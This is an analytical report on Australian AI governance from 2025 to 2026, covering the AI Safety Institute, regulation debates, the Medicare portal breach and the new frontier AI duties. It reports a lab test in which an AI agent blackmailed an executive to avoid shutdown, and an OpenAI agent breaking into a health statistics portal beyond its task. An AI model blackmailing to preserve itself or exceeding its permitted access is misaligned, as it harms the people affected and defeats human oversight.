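Charlton cited a laboratory test to show why this matters. In the test, an AI agent managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive over the affair in 96% of trials. Charlton stressed that researchers had engineered the scenario and that nobody had seen such blackmail in the real world. He argued that testers were finding such behaviour while it was still confined to the laboratory. That was too optimistic about AI agents in general, because an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian health department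 website the month before, as the American network ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

The Institute's remit covers both what models can do and how their use affects people, so it also has to divide its time between such frontier risks and everyday harms like discrimination, scams and unsafe products. Charlton said good policy must consider both, but he spent most of the speech on frontier risks. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, called the speech the most detailed public account so far of the Institute's work, but still wanted the government to be more ambitious.

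### Cooperation with other countries and companies

Australia was sharing AI tests with other countries before it had its own institute, which is small and gains a lot from sharing them. Australia is a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members test models together to compare methods and measure risks more accurately. The Institute's *About us* page lists Australian contributions to exercises on testing foundation models (the general-purpose models underneath many products), on how AI performs in different languages, and on whether agents leak data, commit fraud or create cyber threats. These are the main published tests linked to the Institute, and researchers from elsewhere in Australia contributed to them.

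In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with Britain and Canada. The British agreement covers joint research on testing and the exchange of information about new capabilities and risks. Charlton said the two agreements gave the Institute access to shared methods and expertise, including what the British institute had learned in its first years. This is probably the cheapest way for Australia to partly make up for the gap in funding. But Britain will set its research priorities to suit its own needs, and Australia will still need its own staff to judge how a risk affects Australian services and law.

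The Institute depends on AI companies for access to their models. It says it works with frontier AI developers on safety and security under memoranda of understanding. It does not name the developers, but they presumably include Anthropic, whose memorandum with Ayres also covered data centres. The Institute has no statutory powers, so a company that refused to provide a model before release would not breach any duty to it.

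Formal cooperation with the United States is less developed, at least in the Institute's own work. Charlton did not mention the proposed technology deal between the two countries when he described the Institute's partnerships in July, and the Institute does not list it among its international activities. In the same month as the British and Canadian agreements, the industry and foreign affairs departments co-hosted a dialogue on AI in Canberra with the United States Studies Centre, a Sydney research centre. *Shaping the future of AI* (2026), the centre's report, describes the dialogue as "Track 1.5", a diplomatic term for talks between officials and outside experts. Such talks can inform policy but do not bind either government.

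## From existing laws to planned rules for frontier AI companies

In August 2025, less than three months after Ayres became minister, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails. In the interim report of its inquiry *Harnessing data and digital technology*, the Commission argued that most of the harm AI could do was familiar, such as fraud or discrimination, and that existing law already dealt with much of it. It wanted regulators to finish looking for gaps in those laws before parliament added new ones, and it worried that broad AI rules would discourage companies from investing in AI or using it.

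The Commission estimated that AI would add more than $116 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure covers AI as a whole, so it does not show how much the guardrails would have cost, which the government needed to know to assess them.

The Commission also proposed that the government first check whether an existing law covers a harm or could be adapted to cover it. If not, the government would try a technology-neutral law, which forbids a harm whatever tool causes it. AI-specific rules would be a last resort, for cases where neither would work. The final report came out in December, after the National AI Plan, and kept this order of preference.

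Ayres did what the Commission advised but gave it little credit. In his Lowy Institute speech, he cited the Commission only for its remark that industrial policy had come back into fashion. On the same day, in *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, he had to explain why he no longer wanted the tougher rules. He called the new approach "the safest option for Australia". When Ferguson pointed out that the government had not always thought so, he replied that it had worked through a process and watched what other governments did.

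### The case against a single act

Ayres's main argument was that AI was already subject to privacy, consumer, workplace safety, intellectual property and criminal law. In his view, a "catch-all" act would repeat some of those rules and make it less clear which agency had to act. He also doubted that a "set and forget" law would keep Australians safe while the technology changed so quickly.

In *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*, Ayres said he would not rule out further regulation if safety required it, and he told Ferguson that agencies needing more powers would get them. The Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the safety part of the National AI Plan, likewise promised "targeted laws where needed". In December 2025, however, Ayres rejected a single law for the whole economy.

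Ayres gave financial scams as one example. Suppose a criminal uses AI to imitate a man's voice and persuades his grandmother to transfer her savings. Existing agencies know their roles and can respond without waiting for a new AI regulator to learn about banking. The police can investigate because fraud is a crime whatever tools the criminal uses. Financial regulators can examine whether her bank should have stopped the payment. The AI Safety Institute can explain to both how the imitation works and whether to expect more of it. If the regulators find that they cannot make banks delay suspicious payments, they can ask the government for that power.

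The approach works less well for the company that made the voice model. Somebody could have checked before the model's release whether it would imitate real people without their consent, but that is not the job of the police or a financial regulator, and the Institute can only advise.

### The missing regulator

Safety advocates had made this objection before the National AI Plan came out. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) described risks from general-purpose models that "no regulator can address alone". The coalition had asked experts about five threats, and most judged government measures inadequate for all five. The share was 86% for the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and 80% for AI agents taking unauthorised actions.

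The coalition campaigns for stricter rules, so its survey is not neutral evidence. But the threat from agents was worth raising, because ten months later one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website.

Gilbert told Ayres that an academic had made a similar criticism, comparing the government's approach to using traffic laws to deal with drones. Ayres called this "a bit of a tangled metaphor" and pointed to the regulators who handle scams. His answer was sound for scams, but the academic's point was that existing laws would not cover some problems. For those, Ayres could offer only the Institute's advice and a promise to legislate later.

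Husic's 2024 proposal already included a way to limit duplication. An act also does not have to be "set and forget", since parliament can let a regulator update the detailed rules. Existing laws can go out of date too, and most were written without AI in mind.

Husic had some support in parliament. The Senate committee that reported in November 2024 wanted a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the economy, and iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* reported that the committee wanted it to cover general-purpose models. The Greens senator David Shoebridge called for an independent AI regulator in July 2026, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*. That month, the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, made the opposite complaint, that the government's plans would wrap AI in bureaucracy.

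### What Ayres said in July 2026

When Albanese announced the AI Standards on 15 July, the ABC's Patricia Karvelas asked Ayres whether Husic had been right about guardrails after all. Ayres did not say, replying that the Prime Minister had announced standards "for large data centres", and he repeated several times that these were the subject of the legislation. When Karvelas asked him to confirm that the legislation was not a broad, catch-all law, he talked instead about how the Office of AI would coordinate policy.

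The next day Melissa Clarke asked whether the standards would expand to cover the ethics of AI and its effects on users, schools and workplaces. Ayres said that ministers were responsible for such questions in their own areas and that the AI Safety Institute would handle safety. He had defended the same division of work in December.

Some of the government's statements suggested something broader. In their press release on the announcement, Albanese and his ministers promised a "world-leading artificial intelligence framework", and Ayres told Karvelas that the Office would focus "in particular" on data centres, which did not exclude other subjects. Still, his remarks that week gave listeners little reason to expect the legislation to regulate frontier models.

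On 20 July the government announced five safety priorities:

- a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build safety into their products
- a second round of privacy reforms
- AI safety at work
- consumer protection, including against surveillance pricing and risks from AI agents that shop for people
- a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies

MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026) reported that the duty of care would be a new law. Some other priorities were much less definite. One was surveillance pricing, the use of AI to charge customers different prices, perhaps according to their income or circumstances. In *Interview on ABC Radio National Breakfast with Sally Sara*, Ayres would not say whether consumer law needed to change to deal with it. He said Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister responsible, would work that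 out.

Ayres was firmer on automated decisions, promising a code of practice for the public service and "always a person" in the chain of responsibility. Sara asked whether Robodebt, a scheme in which an earlier government used automation to raise unlawful welfare debts, had shown the need for human oversight. Ayres mostly blamed the ministers who ran it.

Ayres told Sara that the five areas had not been "highlighted previously in public discussion". His joint release with Leigh, Charlton and other ministers was more accurate, describing the priorities as a way to "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts". The government had been reviewing consumer law since before Ayres took office. In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, Fraser (2026) welcomed the government's renewed energy but questioned whether the plan was coherent.

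The five priorities applied the existing-law approach, with each minister responsible for addressing a different kind of harm. The duty of care came closest to regulating developers. None specifically addressed securing the most capable models while companies were still building and testing them.

### The Medicare portal breach

By then that problem had already occurred in Australia, though the government did not know it. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or other personal information.

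Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
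| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the incident, during a review of billions of agent runs, and then at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day.

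The government then took nine days to tell the people who most needed to know, including the national cyber security coordinator and the Institute, which Ayres had described as at the heart of the government's approach. Emails show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to announce it themselves.

The breach was a clear case of the problem that critics had described, because the developer was the party that knew what had happened and it chose when and how to report it. The breach did not prove that Australia needed a single AI act, since better handling of one inbox would have saved several days.

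Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", and in September the government ordered a rapid review by its own agencies. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) describes two, which ask the government to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply with regulation. Agreeing to consider a measure is a fairly modest commitment, but the government went further on reporting the same day by promising to make it compulsory.

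### The parliamentary committee

Parliament had begun its own inquiry before anyone in Canberra knew of the breach. Both houses agreed on 20 August to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The opposition said the idea had been its own and that it was pleased the government backed it (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

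The committee sent Albanese its early advice in a letter on 12 October. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not have covered models trained elsewhere. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reporting.

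Pocock, who was worried about the committee's independence, said an adviser in the Prime Minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported that AAP had seen the marked-up copy, in which a senior adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages. The committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal co-chair, Jonno Duniam, insisted that it was working independently. The markings don't show whether the committee changed its advice in response, but they make the letter weaker evidence of independent pressure on the government.

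The final report came out in late November with more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported the regulator that Albanese had already announced. It also wanted a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and payment for creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that none of this was yet law. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also favoured training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

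### Six duties and a regulator

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the AI Standards would also cover the safety and security of frontier AI. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six duties. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
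- tell the government about cyber security incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain a safety and security framework
- adapt as standards change with the technology

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties and could impose heavy penalties. Albanese told reporters that the country had to "shape AI rather than AI shape us" and that other countries had shown what happened "without guardrails or standards". His government had set aside a policy of AI "guardrails" a year earlier.

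The new duties resemble the 2024 guardrails in some ways, but they bind far fewer companies.

| | Mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Frontier AI duties, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Outside checks | A conformity assessment before sale, with the assessor undecided | Independent assessment of models |
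| Serious incidents | Deployers report failures to the developer | Companies report incidents to the government |
| People affected by AI | Notice that AI is involved, and a way to contest the outcome | No equivalent among the six duties |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the type of law | A new regulator with heavy penalties |

Under the November duties, for example, neither the developer of the CV scanner in the 2024 paper nor the supermarket chain using it would have to do anything unless it was also a frontier AI company. Applicants would still depend on discrimination and privacy law and on whatever resulted from the July priorities.

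The November plan is better designed for an incident like the Medicare breach than the 2024 duties were. Many of those duties concerned systems being prepared for market, but the OpenAI agent was internal. Security controls during development are directly relevant to such a system, and compulsory reporting would have given OpenAI a deadline if the law set one. It is harder to say whether Australia could enforce these requirements against a company that builds and tests its models overseas.

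The plan also weakens two of Ayres's arguments from December. He had said that an AI law would duplicate the work of existing regulators, but none of them had been responsible for frontier developers, so a regulator for those companies would duplicate relatively little. The sixth duty addresses his fear that a law would become outdated. His objection to a single act for every use of AI still stands, and the government has not proposed such an act.

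In July the legislation was about where data centres get their power and water. Four months later the same bill was also meant to regulate how companies build and test their models. The government had moved from advice and voluntary agreements to legal duties for frontier AI, a bigger change than the "steady evolution" Ayres had described in July.

### Reactions and the state of the bill

OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. The defence minister, Richard Marles, stressed the need for independent assessment of models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese called Australia "a first mover", although the European Union had already placed similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the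 plan as the government's response to the June breach. The breach explains the timing well, but the 2024 guardrails paper had already proposed testing general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted the country to attract the computing power used to train models, and saw its copyright licensing arrangements as the main obstacle. The duties apply to companies that operate in Australia, so the regulator would have some influence over any developer that wants Australian customers, though a government has more influence over a company with expensive buildings in its territory. Arabia's proposal would also reopen the copyright dispute that Ayres had left to the Attorney-General.

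Ayres, who had spent a year defending the earlier approach, appears to have said little in public about the new duties. Albanese and Marles made the case for them on the day of the announcement, and press coverage quoted them rather than Ayres. The government has yet to introduce a bill. On 1 December, Information Age still expected the AI safety legislation in 2027. Until parliament passes it, Australian law imposes none of the six duties on frontier AI companies.
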